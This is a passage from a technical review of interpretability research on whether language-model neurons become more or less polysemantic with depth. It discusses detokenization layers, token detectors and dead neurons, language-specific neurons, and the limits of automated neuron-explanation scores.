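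Busigin and Pinter also argue that this MLP doesn't look words up as a key-value memory would, because the match with the whole word improved smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they scaled the MLP's output from zero to normal strength. This argument seems weak. They scaled the MLP's output rather than its input, and gradually adding a stored value to the residual stream would also produce a smooth change.

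All 12 models in the experiment joined word pieces in the same two steps, but some needed many more layers than others. The table shows, for seven of these models, how many layers (counting layer 0) it took before the stream at the last piece carried enough information to close 80% of the gap for two-piece words.

| Model | Position encoding | Total layers | Layers needed | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
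| Pythia 410M | rotary | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 9% |
| OPT 1.3B | learned | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| OPT 6.7B | learned | 32 | 11 | 34% |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 8 | 17% |

Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, needed the fewest layers, while those that add a learned vector for each absolute position needed more. Busigin and Pinter suggest that the models with learned vectors must first compute which token is the previous one, but they haven't tested this.

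The three Pythia models all needed four layers to join two-piece words, although they have 16, 24 and 32 layers in total. Deeper models therefore don't use proportionally more layers for detokenization, at least in this family. Those four layers make up the whole first quarter of Pythia 1B but only half of the first quarter of Pythia 6.9B.

These experiments concern whole layers rather than individual neurons, so they show where models join word pieces but not how many words each neuron helps join. The method also requires a single-token version of each word for comparison, which excludes phrases like "social security".

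### Single-word detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either active or exactly zero, and it is easy to record which tokens activate it. They called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared.

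The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title", so they are monosemantic. Different layers mostly cover different words. No layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover over 10,000. More than 80% of the detectors write a vector that points away from the tokens that activate them, which helps remove the current word from the residual stream as the model moves towards predicting the next one. Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons in early-middle layers mainly strengthen the direction they detect, but both findings can be true because token detectors are a small minority of neurons.

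Some early neurons respond to position in the text, regardless of the words. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons each activate only at certain positions, and together they cover every position. An annotator who read only the words would find no pattern in the examples that activate such a neuron most strongly.

The early layers also contain many dead neurons, which never activated once across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons are dead, but the second half of the network has no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues conclude that early layers have fewer concepts per neuron than later ones. They think this is because the number of simple word patterns is limited, so many of them can have their own neurons in early layers, while the abstract concepts in later layers far outnumber the neurons.

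Voita and colleagues' evidence for the early half of this claim is incomplete. Each layer of the 66-billion-parameter model has more than 35,000 neurons, so all its token detectors together would fill less than a sixth of one layer. The criterion is strict, and many other neurons may come close to meeting it, but most living neurons in the early layers are not known to be monosemantic. Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect three-token sequences, but they allowed up to 50 sequences per neuron, so a neuron that responded to 50 unrelated phrases would pass.

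There is even less evidence about later layers. Voita and colleagues counted the tokens that activate each neuron, but only for neurons in the first half of the network. They base their claim that later neurons each represent more concepts on the absence of dead neurons in those layers and a general argument about how many abstract concepts there are.

Much of the disagreement with Gurnee and colleagues arises from counting different patterns. A large model could dedicate neurons to a good part of a 50,000-token vocabulary. But that vocabulary allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and even if only a tiny fraction matter, they could easily outnumber the neurons. An early layer could therefore contain dedicated neurons for some common words and shared neurons for many rarer phrases. Neither study measured what proportion of a layer's neurons falls into each group.

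### Why would a crowded layer leave neurons unused?

The common explanation for polysemanticity in early layers is that features share neurons because there are too few neurons. This doesn't easily explain why 70% of the neurons in some early layers are dead.

Some of these neurons may not be dead. A neuron that responds only to a phrase occurring once in 100 million tokens would probably stay silent on 20 million. Voita and colleagues point out that this would support their view, because such a neuron would be dedicated to one rare thing. A neuron that responded to a hundred phrases of that rarity would have activated about 20 times, so the silent neurons are unlikely to be the heavily shared kind that Gurnee and colleagues describe.

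Training may also make neurons unusable. When a ReLU neuron's input is negative, its output is zero and so is its gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights. A neuron whose input is negative on all text can't recover through changes to its own weights, only through changes in earlier parts of the model that alter what it receives.

*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) tracks neuron activity during training in a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer. At the start of training, 97% of the first layer's neurons activated at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. By the end, only 13% did, compared with 96% in the last layer. Forcing every neuron that was inactive at step 50,000 to stay at zero for the rest of a million-step run made no measurable difference to accuracy.

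They then trained a new model in which each layer was only as wide as the number of neurons the first model had used. Its first layer used only 1,364 of 7,455 neurons, about the same proportion as before, and the model performed substantially worse. If the idle neurons had been surplus, the new model should have used nearly all of its neurons and performed as well as the first. Wild and Anderson suggest that only a certain fraction of a layer's randomly initialised neurons start out in a state that training can use. If so, a layer could be short of usable neurons even though most of its neurons are idle. They didn't test this, and because they narrowed every layer at once, the loss of performance may not come from the first layer.

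The neurons that aren't dead also behave differently in the two studies. In OPT, the layers with the most dead neurons are the ones whose other neurons activate most rarely, as one would expect of detectors for particular words. In Wild and Anderson's model, only 13% of the first layer's neurons are used at all, and about 4% are active on a typical token. Each used neuron is therefore active on roughly 30% of tokens on average, compared with 3% in the last layer. These first-layer neurons could represent a few very common features or many rarer ones, but they can't be detectors for single rare words. So a large number of unused neurons doesn't imply that the rest are monosemantic.

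### Are OPT and Pythia comparable?

Pythia uses GeLU, which lets a small gradient through when the input is slightly negative, so its neurons should recover more easily. GeLU's outputs are almost never exactly zero, so one would need to choose a threshold before calling any neuron dead. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) isolated the effect of the activation function by training OPT 1.3B from scratch with ReLU, GeLU and SiLU (another smooth function). The three versions performed about equally well, but the ReLU version had many more inactive neurons per token. A difference in activation function could therefore account for part of the contrast between the two families.

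ReLU probably doesn't fully account for dead neurons, since it is evidently not enough on its own to kill them. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has none. Voita and colleagues note that this model normalises after each attention and MLP block, while the other OPT models normalise before. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) also found that in other ReLU transformers each input activates only a few neurons, but every neuron is active for some input. The same paper found that the inputs to GeLU neurons are also strongly skewed towards negative values, so GeLU models may have many neurons that are nearly silent.

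Low activity in early layers also appears in a newer design, the gated MLP. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with gated ReLU MLPs and a penalty on activations. On average, fewer than 30 of a layer's 5,632 neurons were active per token. The first two layers were the least active, and activity then peaked within the first half of the network. Because of the penalty, it's hard to say how much of this pattern would appear in an ordinary model. Neurons that are inactive on most tokens also aren't necessarily dead.

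OPT and Pythia also differ in position encoding, which matters for any comparison by layer. At layer 8, OPT 6.7B is still in the middle of detokenization, while Pythia 6.9B is well past it. Busigin and Pinter found no such split by activation function, since GPT-2 uses GeLU and detokenizes nearly as slowly as OPT. If early neurons in OPT and Pythia do differ in how many features they have, ReLU is only one possible reason. Testing it would require counting the n-grams per neuron in two models that differ only in activation function.

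## Do the middle layers contain neurons devoted to a single feature?

The main evidence that the middle layers contain single-feature neurons comes from Pythia, where Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that stay active throughout one kind of text, such as French prose or Go code. Each of these "context neurons" seems to respond to a single feature. Later studies of multilingual models, however, found language-specific neurons in every layer, with most near the output and the fewest in the second quarter of the network.

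### Neurons for French, Go and patents

Gurnee and colleagues probed for nine features in each of three kinds of context: the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of GitHub files, and the part of Pythia's training data a text came from, such as Wikipedia or the US patent office.

These features belong to a whole text, so the probes used each neuron's average activation over a sequence of up to 512 tokens. An average can't distinguish a neuron that is active on all French text from one that is active only on French nouns. The researchers therefore also recorded the activation on every token for the neurons that the probes picked out.

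The paper describes three of these neurons in detail, one each for French, Go code and patent text. The Go neuron is number 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but the neuron activates on that token only in Go code, so it must depend on the surrounding text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one role of context neurons is to distinguish uses of the same token in different contexts.

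They also tested the effect of removing these neurons by fixing one neuron at zero on every token and measuring the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token). The loss rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed in others. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 0.2%.

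### Why does one neuron matter so little in the larger model?

Part of the gap may come from comparing different features. The paper's language neurons come from the 70-million-parameter model, while its context neurons in the largest model identify a text's source. Knowing that a text is French changes the probability of almost every word, but knowing that an English text is a patent probably changes much less.

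If the gap is real, it has at least three possible explanations. The larger model may have redundant neurons that carry the same information. It may have split the feature among several neurons that each detect part of it. Or the neuron may detect its context accurately but have little effect on the rest of the model.

Even in the smallest Pythia model, a neuron can detect a feature well without its removal having much effect on the loss. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found 229 neurons that could distinguish German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Removing any one of them usually had no noticeable effect on the loss. The main exception was neuron 669 in layer 3. Removing it, by fixing it at its average activation on English text, raised the loss on German by more than 10% in the trained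 model. Its F1 had reached 0.9 by the 13th saved checkpoint, but removing it at checkpoint 20 still raised the loss by only 0.4%.

Neuron 669 directly raises the probability of common German tokens. It also affects predictions through neurons in later layers that complete common German three-token sequences, because these neurons activate only if neuron 669 is active. Removing neuron 669 more than doubled the loss on 189 sequences that the researchers chose for their dependence on it.

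There is also some evidence for more specialized neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports many language-specific neurons throughout a model, none of which controls the output language by itself. Some seem to have narrow roles, such as one in layer 31 that responds to Arabic grammatical forms in religious or formal text.

Removing many neurons at once can have a large effect. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on 616 Spanish neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.13% of the model's total. Replacing their activations with their averages on other languages raised the loss on Spanish by 1.84, so the model gave the correct next token roughly a sixth of its former probability. Shifting the activations of 616 random neurons by a comparable amount raised the loss by only 0.014.

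Language neurons matter collectively, but this result fits both redundant neurons and neurons that each cover a separate part of a language. Removing the neurons one at a time and adding up the effects could distinguish the two. If the neurons were redundant, the others would compensate for each removal, and the sum would fall far short of the effect of removing the whole group, whereas it should come closer to the group effect if each neuron covered a separate part of Spanish.

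### Why only "seemingly" monosemantic?

Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic but stress that this is extremely hard to prove. One difficulty is deciding what the feature is. The French neuron also activates on French names and other words strongly associated with France when they appear in non-French text. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside code comments. We could call these exceptions errors, or we could define the features as "associated with French" and "code that a computer would execute", in which case the neurons behave consistently.

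Two verb neurons in Pythia 6.9B don't match any category in the probing data. Neuron 8915 in layer 8 activates on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles that modify nouns. Neuron 7566 in layer 9 activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or several other grammatical types. Neither neuron looks polysemantic in the sense of responding to unrelated things such as dice and poetry, but it is hard to say whether each represents one feature or several related ones.

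A more serious problem is that a neuron could have a second, rare feature that nobody has noticed, because averaging makes such features easy to miss. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on every French token, and also on one unrelated phrase that takes up a single token in each 512-token English sequence. Its average would be 2 on French and 0.004 on English, so it would score as an almost perfect French detector in a probe. The ablation test has the same weakness, because worse predictions after one token in 512 would barely change the average loss on English. Recording the activation on every token captures the rare feature, but someone still has to look for it among millions of other activations.

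The French neuron might also respond to unrelated features that don't show up in the probing data, as the early phrase neurons did. Gurnee and colleagues say that ruling this out would require examining its strongest activations in text that should contain little French. Even this check might miss a sufficiently rare feature.

### How close to the middle are they?

The table shows the relative depth of each neuron whose exact position is given above, measured as the share of the model's layers that come before it.

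| Neuron | Model | Layer (counting from 0) | Total layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German context | Pythia 70M | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Go context | Pythia 1B | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Passive verbs and others | Pythia 6.9B | 8 | 32 | 25% |
| Most non-passive verbs | Pythia 6.9B | 9 | 32 | 28% |

"Middle" is a fair description of the German neuron and a reasonable one for the Go neuron. The verb neurons are only just past the first quarter of the layers, where Gurnee and colleagues separate early layers from later ones. "After detokenization" might describe all but the German neuron more precisely, since Busigin and Pinter found that Pythia models of these two larger sizes finish joining two-piece words within their first four layers, but did not report a figure for the 70-million-parameter model.

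Four neurons are too few to show where such neurons are most common. Gurnee and colleagues say they found context neurons mostly in middle layers, but they report probe scores for context features only from the best layer of each model. They compare the best neuron in every layer of Pythia 6.9B for two facts about people, their gender and whether they are alive, but not for languages or code. The paper's code and data are public, so other researchers could make that comparison.

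### Counting language-specific neurons in every layer

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, did count neurons by layer, and concluded that neurons specific to one language are mainly in the bottom and top layers. They ran several models on Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. For each neuron, they measured pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero. They then rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and calculated the entropy:

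qₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when most of a neuron's activity falls in one or two languages. For example, a neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of six other languages has a LAPE of about 0.75 (using natural logarithms). If it were also active on 60% of Spanish tokens, its LAPE would be about 1.03. A neuron that is equally active in all seven languages has the maximum LAPE, log 7, or about 1.95.

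Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, after excluding those that weren't often active in any language. In LLaMA-2 70B, a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language to avoid exclusion.

That model has 80 layers. The paper's full counts show 6,884 language-specific neurons in the second layer, an average of 99 per layer in layers 5 to 47, and over 1,000 in each of the last four. They also show a smaller peak, not mentioned in the paper's summary, of 762 at layer 60. The count then falls by half before the final rise.

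The next table divides each model into quarters. The LLaMA-2 figures come from Tang and colleagues' counts. The other two rows use counts from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, which applied LAPE to the same seven languages. The LLaMA-2 figures count a neuron once for each language it is specific to.

| Model | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
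|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 28% | 6% | 25% | 40% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 27% | 7% | 22% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 4% | 24% | 67% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 14% | 2% | 20% | 64% |

In all four models, the second quarter of the layers has the smallest share of language neurons. In Pythia, that quarter contains the Go neuron and both verb neurons. The third quarter, which would include the German neuron, has a substantial share.

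The claim about bottom layers fits LLaMA-2 but holds less widely than the claim about top layers. In BLOOM, a 30-layer multilingual model that Tang and colleagues also tested, the first ten layers have almost no language-specific neurons and the last ten have about 99% of them. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages and also found little activity in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with most language neurons in layers 17 to 28. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports a peak in the early layers of LLaMA-2 7B, but in the multilingual models it covers, language neurons are concentrated in the upper layers.

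### Models, measures or definitions?

The early peak seems to depend on the model. The first eight of 32 layers contain 28% of the language neurons in LLaMA-2 7B but 5% in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the table uses the same measure and languages for both. The two studies used different amounts of text, but the larger set of languages gave a similar result for Llama 3.1.

LAPE counts only how often an activation is above zero, so it misses neurons that are active in every language but much more strongly in one. It also misses neurons whose activations are negative in one language and positive in the others, which is possible because the activation function in these models can output small negative numbers. The 2026 study of language neurons therefore compared the full distribution of each neuron's activations between languages. LAPE had assigned 61 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to English, and removing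 them had no measurable effect. The new method found 188 English neurons, and removing them raised the loss on English by 1.47.

With this correction, language neurons are more concentrated in the late layers. The new method places 80% of the neurons specific to a single language in the last quarter of Llama 3.1 8B and only 2% in the second quarter. LAPE's selection has 67% in the last quarter.

The location of these neurons also depends on the kind of feature. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu et al., 2025) applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The selected neurons were mostly in the bottom layers, with a smaller peak around three quarters of the way through, but those exclusive to one programming language tended to be near the top. So in Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons LAPE selects are mostly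 late for human languages and mostly early for programming languages. Neither result suggests that neurons exclusive to Go are typically 38% of the way through the model.

Language-specific neurons also aren't necessarily monosemantic. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes, a neuron that several languages share still counts as specific to them if its LAPE is low enough. In LLaMA-2 70B, about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap. LAPE also ignores what a neuron responds to within a language. A neuron that is active on 30% of Chinese tokens because of one feature and on another 30% because of an unrelated one would still count as language-specific. This could explain how up to 24% of neurons in the second layer of LLaMA-2 70B are language-specific even if early neurons mostly detect unrelated phrases, since many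 of them may detect unrelated phrases in the same language.

Neurons in the bottom and top layers may also have a different function from Pythia's context neurons. Tang and colleagues suggest that bottom layers convert text from different languages into a shared representation, and that top layers convert it back into a particular language. In support, they found that a model's representations of translated texts quickly become more similar in the early layers and then gradually diverge. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) adds that languages whose early representations are already close to English, such as Dutch and Italian, have far fewer early language-specific neurons. On this view, many late French-specific neurons help produce French words, while the French context neuron mainly detects that the text is French.

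A model can still represent the language of its input in the second quarter of its layers, where language neurons are scarce. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained classifiers to identify about 200 languages from sentence representations in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The average F1 was between 0.88 and 0.91 in every layer. The residual stream can carry this information forward from earlier layers, so neurons in the second quarter don't need to compute it again.

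Gurnee and colleagues and Tang and colleagues could therefore both be largely right about the neurons they found. One French neuron in a middle layer shows that such neurons exist there, but it barely changes a count of language neurons by layer. Even the second quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's layers has 204 language neurons by LAPE, or about 25 per layer. The evidence does conflict with the stronger claim that context neurons are mostly in middle layers, at least for human languages in these multilingual models.

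Neither approach measures how polysemantic a typical middle-layer neuron is. Tang and colleagues fixed the number of language neurons in advance by taking the 1% with the lowest LAPE scores, so their totals can't show how common dedicated neurons are. In Llama 3.1 8B, the layer with the most LAPE neurons has 691, less than 5% of its 14,336 neurons. Each of the remaining neurons could respond to one feature or dozens.

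## How do automated explanation scores change from layer to layer?

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400. They scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. This method covers every neuron, whereas probing only finds neurons for features that a researcher has already thought of and so leaves most of a layer unexamined. The scores are mostly low and tend to fall with depth. This trend does not by itself contradict the claim that early layers are the most polysemantic, because a description can score badly for reasons other than polysemanticity, and a polysemantic neuron can score well.

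### From a description to a score

The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts of text and record the neuron's activation on every token. They then give GPT-4 the 20 excerpts with the highest activations, formatted as lists of tokens with their activations on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a description such as "color-related words". *Automated Interpretability*, a review of the method (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), reports that the highest-activation excerpts led to better descriptions than random ones did.

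Next, a simulator (GPT-4 again) receives the description and some text, but no activations. For each token, it gives a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted activations sₜ and the real ones aₜ over all tokens t:

score = Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √(Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)²)

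Here s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

Bills and colleagues also tested whether a description captures the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much its next-token predictions changed (D_sim). They then repeated this with every activation replaced by the neuron's average (D_mean). The ablation score is 1 − D_sim/D_mean, so a description that does no better than the average scores 0. This score takes a lot of compute, and they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

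The result also depends on the text used for scoring. Many neurons rarely activate on random text, so a small random sample gives little information about them. Bills and colleagues therefore also computed a "top-and-random" score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes this score as using ten excerpts, five with some of the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random.

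This choice matters a lot for polysemanticity. Random text contains everything a neuron responds to, in its natural proportions, so a large enough sample would show when a description covers only one of several features. The top-and-random score mainly reflects how well the description fits the neuron's strongest activations. Atkinson and Feucht explain that it was partly a way to evaluate the method as if polysemanticity had already been solved.

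### What the scores look like in GPT-2 XL

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 0.151. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or only 0.6% of the total. OpenAI adds that most of these well-explained neurons are not very interesting.

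Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fall with depth, as does *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the published data. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, and that this may be why the method works poorly on larger models.

Layer 10, about a fifth of the way through the model, has an average score of 0.147, slightly below the overall average. If later layers score lower still, the first ten must score well above the overall average. For example, if layers 10 to 47 averaged 0.12, layers 0 to 9 would have to average about 0.27. Much of the fall would then happen early in the model, assuming that both published averages use the same kind of text.

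Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that are easier to describe than single neurons. They started from a random direction, then alternated between having GPT-4 describe it and adjusting it to better fit the activations simulated from that description. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, higher than roughly 98.5% of neurons. So the low scores of layer 10's neurons don't mean that everything the layer represents is too abstract for GPT-4 to describe.

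The neurons in layer 10 could plausibly be mixtures of these cleaner features, but the search selected directions for being easy to describe and may have missed features that are just as real but much harder to put into words. It also covered only one layer, so we can't tell from it whether neurons in other layers are more or less mixed.

### How much does mixing lower a score?

Suppose a neuron responds to m features that never occur together, each present on a fraction q of tokens. Its activation is 1 when any of them is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that GPT-4's description names only one of the features, and that the simulator predicts 1 when that feature is present and 0 otherwise.

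The neuron is then active on a fraction mq of tokens, while the simulator predicts activity on a fraction q, and is right every time. The covariance between the two is q − (mq)(q) = q(1 − mq). Their variances are mq(1 − mq) and q(1 − q). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

score = √((1 − mq) / (m(1 − q)))

The score is 0.69 for two features that are each present on 5% of tokens, and 0.30 for ten features at 1% each. For rare features, the score is close to 1/√m, where m is the number of features, so a score of 0.15 would correspond to about 44 features.

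GPT-2 XL's scores don't support this reading, because a correlation stays the same if we swap the two things being compared. Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "violet", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to colour words. If there are ten colour words and each makes up 1% of tokens, the score is again 0.30. A low score could therefore mean that the neuron is polysemantic and its description is too narrow, or that the neuron is monosemantic and its description is too broad. The second case is a concern here because *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* notes that GPT-4's descriptions tend to use general terms where specific ones would fit the data better.

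A polysemantic neuron can also score well. If GPT-4 had listed all ten features, the score would have been 1, even if the features had nothing in common. Bills and colleagues asked for short descriptions, so long lists are unlikely, but a short description such as "dice and poetry" could easily cover all the features of a neuron that has only two or three.

Features of unequal strength can also hide mixing. Suppose one of the ten features produces an activation of 2 and the other nine still produce 1. A description of the strong feature would score 0.55 on random text, up from 0.30. But the neuron's top excerpts would all come from the strong feature. If none of the other nine appeared in the excerpts used for scoring, the description would get a perfect top-and-random score.

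### Why might later neurons be harder to explain?

OpenAI lists two possible reasons for low scores besides polysemanticity. A neuron's behaviour may be too complex to describe briefly, or the neuron may represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Poor descriptions may also lower the scores. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than humans did, and its scores improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions using the neuron's activations on them. But human descriptions also scored poorly, so GPT-4's weaker descriptions don't fully explain the low scores.

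Another likely cause is that neurons in later layers depend more on context. To see how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on the current token alone, Bills and colleagues compared their descriptions with a lookup table of the neuron's average activation for each token, and with GPT-4's description of the table's top entries. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison for each layer of a six-layer model.

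For each neuron, a lookup table was built from half of the 20 excerpts with the highest activations and tested on the other half. A neuron counted as firing when its activation was more than half its maximum. A graph was also built for each neuron, recording the token it fires on and the earlier tokens required for the neuron to fire. The results table gives the averages for each layer.

| Layer | Lookup precision | Lookup recall | Lookup F1 | Graph F1 |
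|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The lookup table gets worse with depth mainly because its precision falls by more than half. In the last layer, the neuron doesn't fire on four out of five tokens that the table flags, even though it fired on the same tokens in other excerpts. Recall falls much less, so most of the tokens that activate a late neuron in the test excerpts also activated it in the other half of the excerpts.

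This points to context rather than the number of features. If a neuron fired on unrelated tokens such as "dice" and "poem" wherever they appeared, a lookup table would list both and be right every time. The table fails when a neuron fires on a token in some contexts but not in others, which can happen whether the neuron has one feature or twenty. For example, it would fail on a neuron for "social security" alone and on a neuron for both "social security" and "prime factors".

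Foote and colleagues also tested the effect of context directly, by removing earlier tokens and measuring how much the activation fell. On average, neurons in later layers needed much more preceding text to activate. One neuron in layer 4 depends on the words "category: reptiles" and also on an earlier "idae", the ending of family names such as Gekkonidae. Another neuron fires on many apparently unrelated tokens when they are part of a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Someone who saw only the tokens would call this neuron highly polysemantic, even though it responds to a single feature, repetition.

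These results come from a small model with the activation function from *Softmax Linear Units*, which is meant to reduce polysemanticity, so late neurons in GPT-2 XL may well be more polysemantic. Still, the same change with depth would lower explanation scores in GPT-2 XL even if every neuron had a single feature. The GPT-2 XL study also used excerpts of only 64 tokens, which may be too short for a neuron that tracks, say, the subject of a long document to behave normally.

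### Can an early neuron be mixed and still score well?

Token detectors are easy to explain. If a neuron fires only on the word "title", GPT-4 can identify the pattern from a few excerpts, and the simulator can predict the neuron's activations by finding the word. Voita and colleagues found thousands of token detectors in the first half of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model. If GPT-2 XL has them too, they would raise the scores of its early layers.

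Sparse probing, by contrast, suggests that many early-layer neurons respond to dozens of unrelated phrases. The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because a top-and-random score can easily miss this mixing. For example, GPT-4 would probably have explained the Pythia neuron whose strongest activations were mostly on one piece of a German word by describing that piece, and the description would have fitted most of the top excerpts.

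The five random excerpts would rarely have corrected it. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 unrelated phrases, each occurring once in 100,000 tokens. Five 64-token excerpts contain 320 tokens, so there is about a 73% chance that none of the 100 phrases appears in them. A description of the one phrase that dominates the top excerpts could then score close to 1. If all the phrases activated the neuron equally, the same description would score only about 0.1 on a very large sample of random text.

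Early layers have higher scores than later ones, but few of their neurons score highly. Even if all 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 were in the first ten layers, they would make up less than 3% of the neurons there. Short descriptions therefore leave much of the behaviour of most early neurons unexplained, and many of these could be the mixed neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe. The scores can't support the common account's next claim, that neurons become less mixed towards the middle layers. If they do, the effect on the scores is too small to outweigh whatever makes later neurons harder to explain.

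### How accurate are the best descriptions?

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons with a score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the neuron's description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description.

The neurons activated on 64% of the strings that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. One neuron, described as "days of the week", activated in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday" at the start of another sentence. Within this group of neurons, those with higher explanation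 scores didn't tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

The low precision isn't surprising given how the score works. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half the description is wrong, but the error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts, which is unlikely.

The recall of 50% is more relevant to polysemanticity because it means even the best-explained neurons often activate on things outside their descriptions. It doesn't mean each neuron has two features, because the figure depends on how many sentences of each kind the test contained, and the researchers counted any activation above zero. They also chose neurons by score and didn't compare layers, so the test can't show whether descriptions miss more in some layers than in others.

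The researchers then tested whether the described neurons affect the model's output. In one example, they gave the model "The year after 2023 is", but replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encoded the year, the model should answer 2001. They ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched a concept such as numbers, verbs or locations, and swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks, this had about as much effect as swapping the same number of random neurons. Choosing the neurons with the highest activations on the relevant tokens had a much larger effect.

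In the first layer, the 20% of neurons most closely tied to the relevant tokens accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. Neurons in middle and later layers had a clear effect only when the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together. No single neuron changed the model's answer in any task. These results are evidence about how widely a model spreads a concept, not about how many concepts each neuron represents, because a hundred monosemantic neurons that all detect numbers would also have little effect individually.

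### Trained explainers and multiple descriptions

Later methods produce much higher scores. Choi and colleagues, at the interpretability organisation Transluce, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They marked strongly activating tokens in the text instead of listing activations as numbers. For each neuron, they sampled 25 descriptions from a model trained on earlier successful descriptions and kept the highest-scoring one. They also trained a smaller model to act as the simulator.

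Neurons in Llama's gated MLPs can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, so each neuron got two descriptions, one for each sign. One neuron, for example, has its highest activations on phrases like "east coast" and its lowest in text about the Pacific Northwest. Whether this is one feature or two is debatable, but a method that used only the highest activations would miss the neuron's response to the Pacific Northwest.

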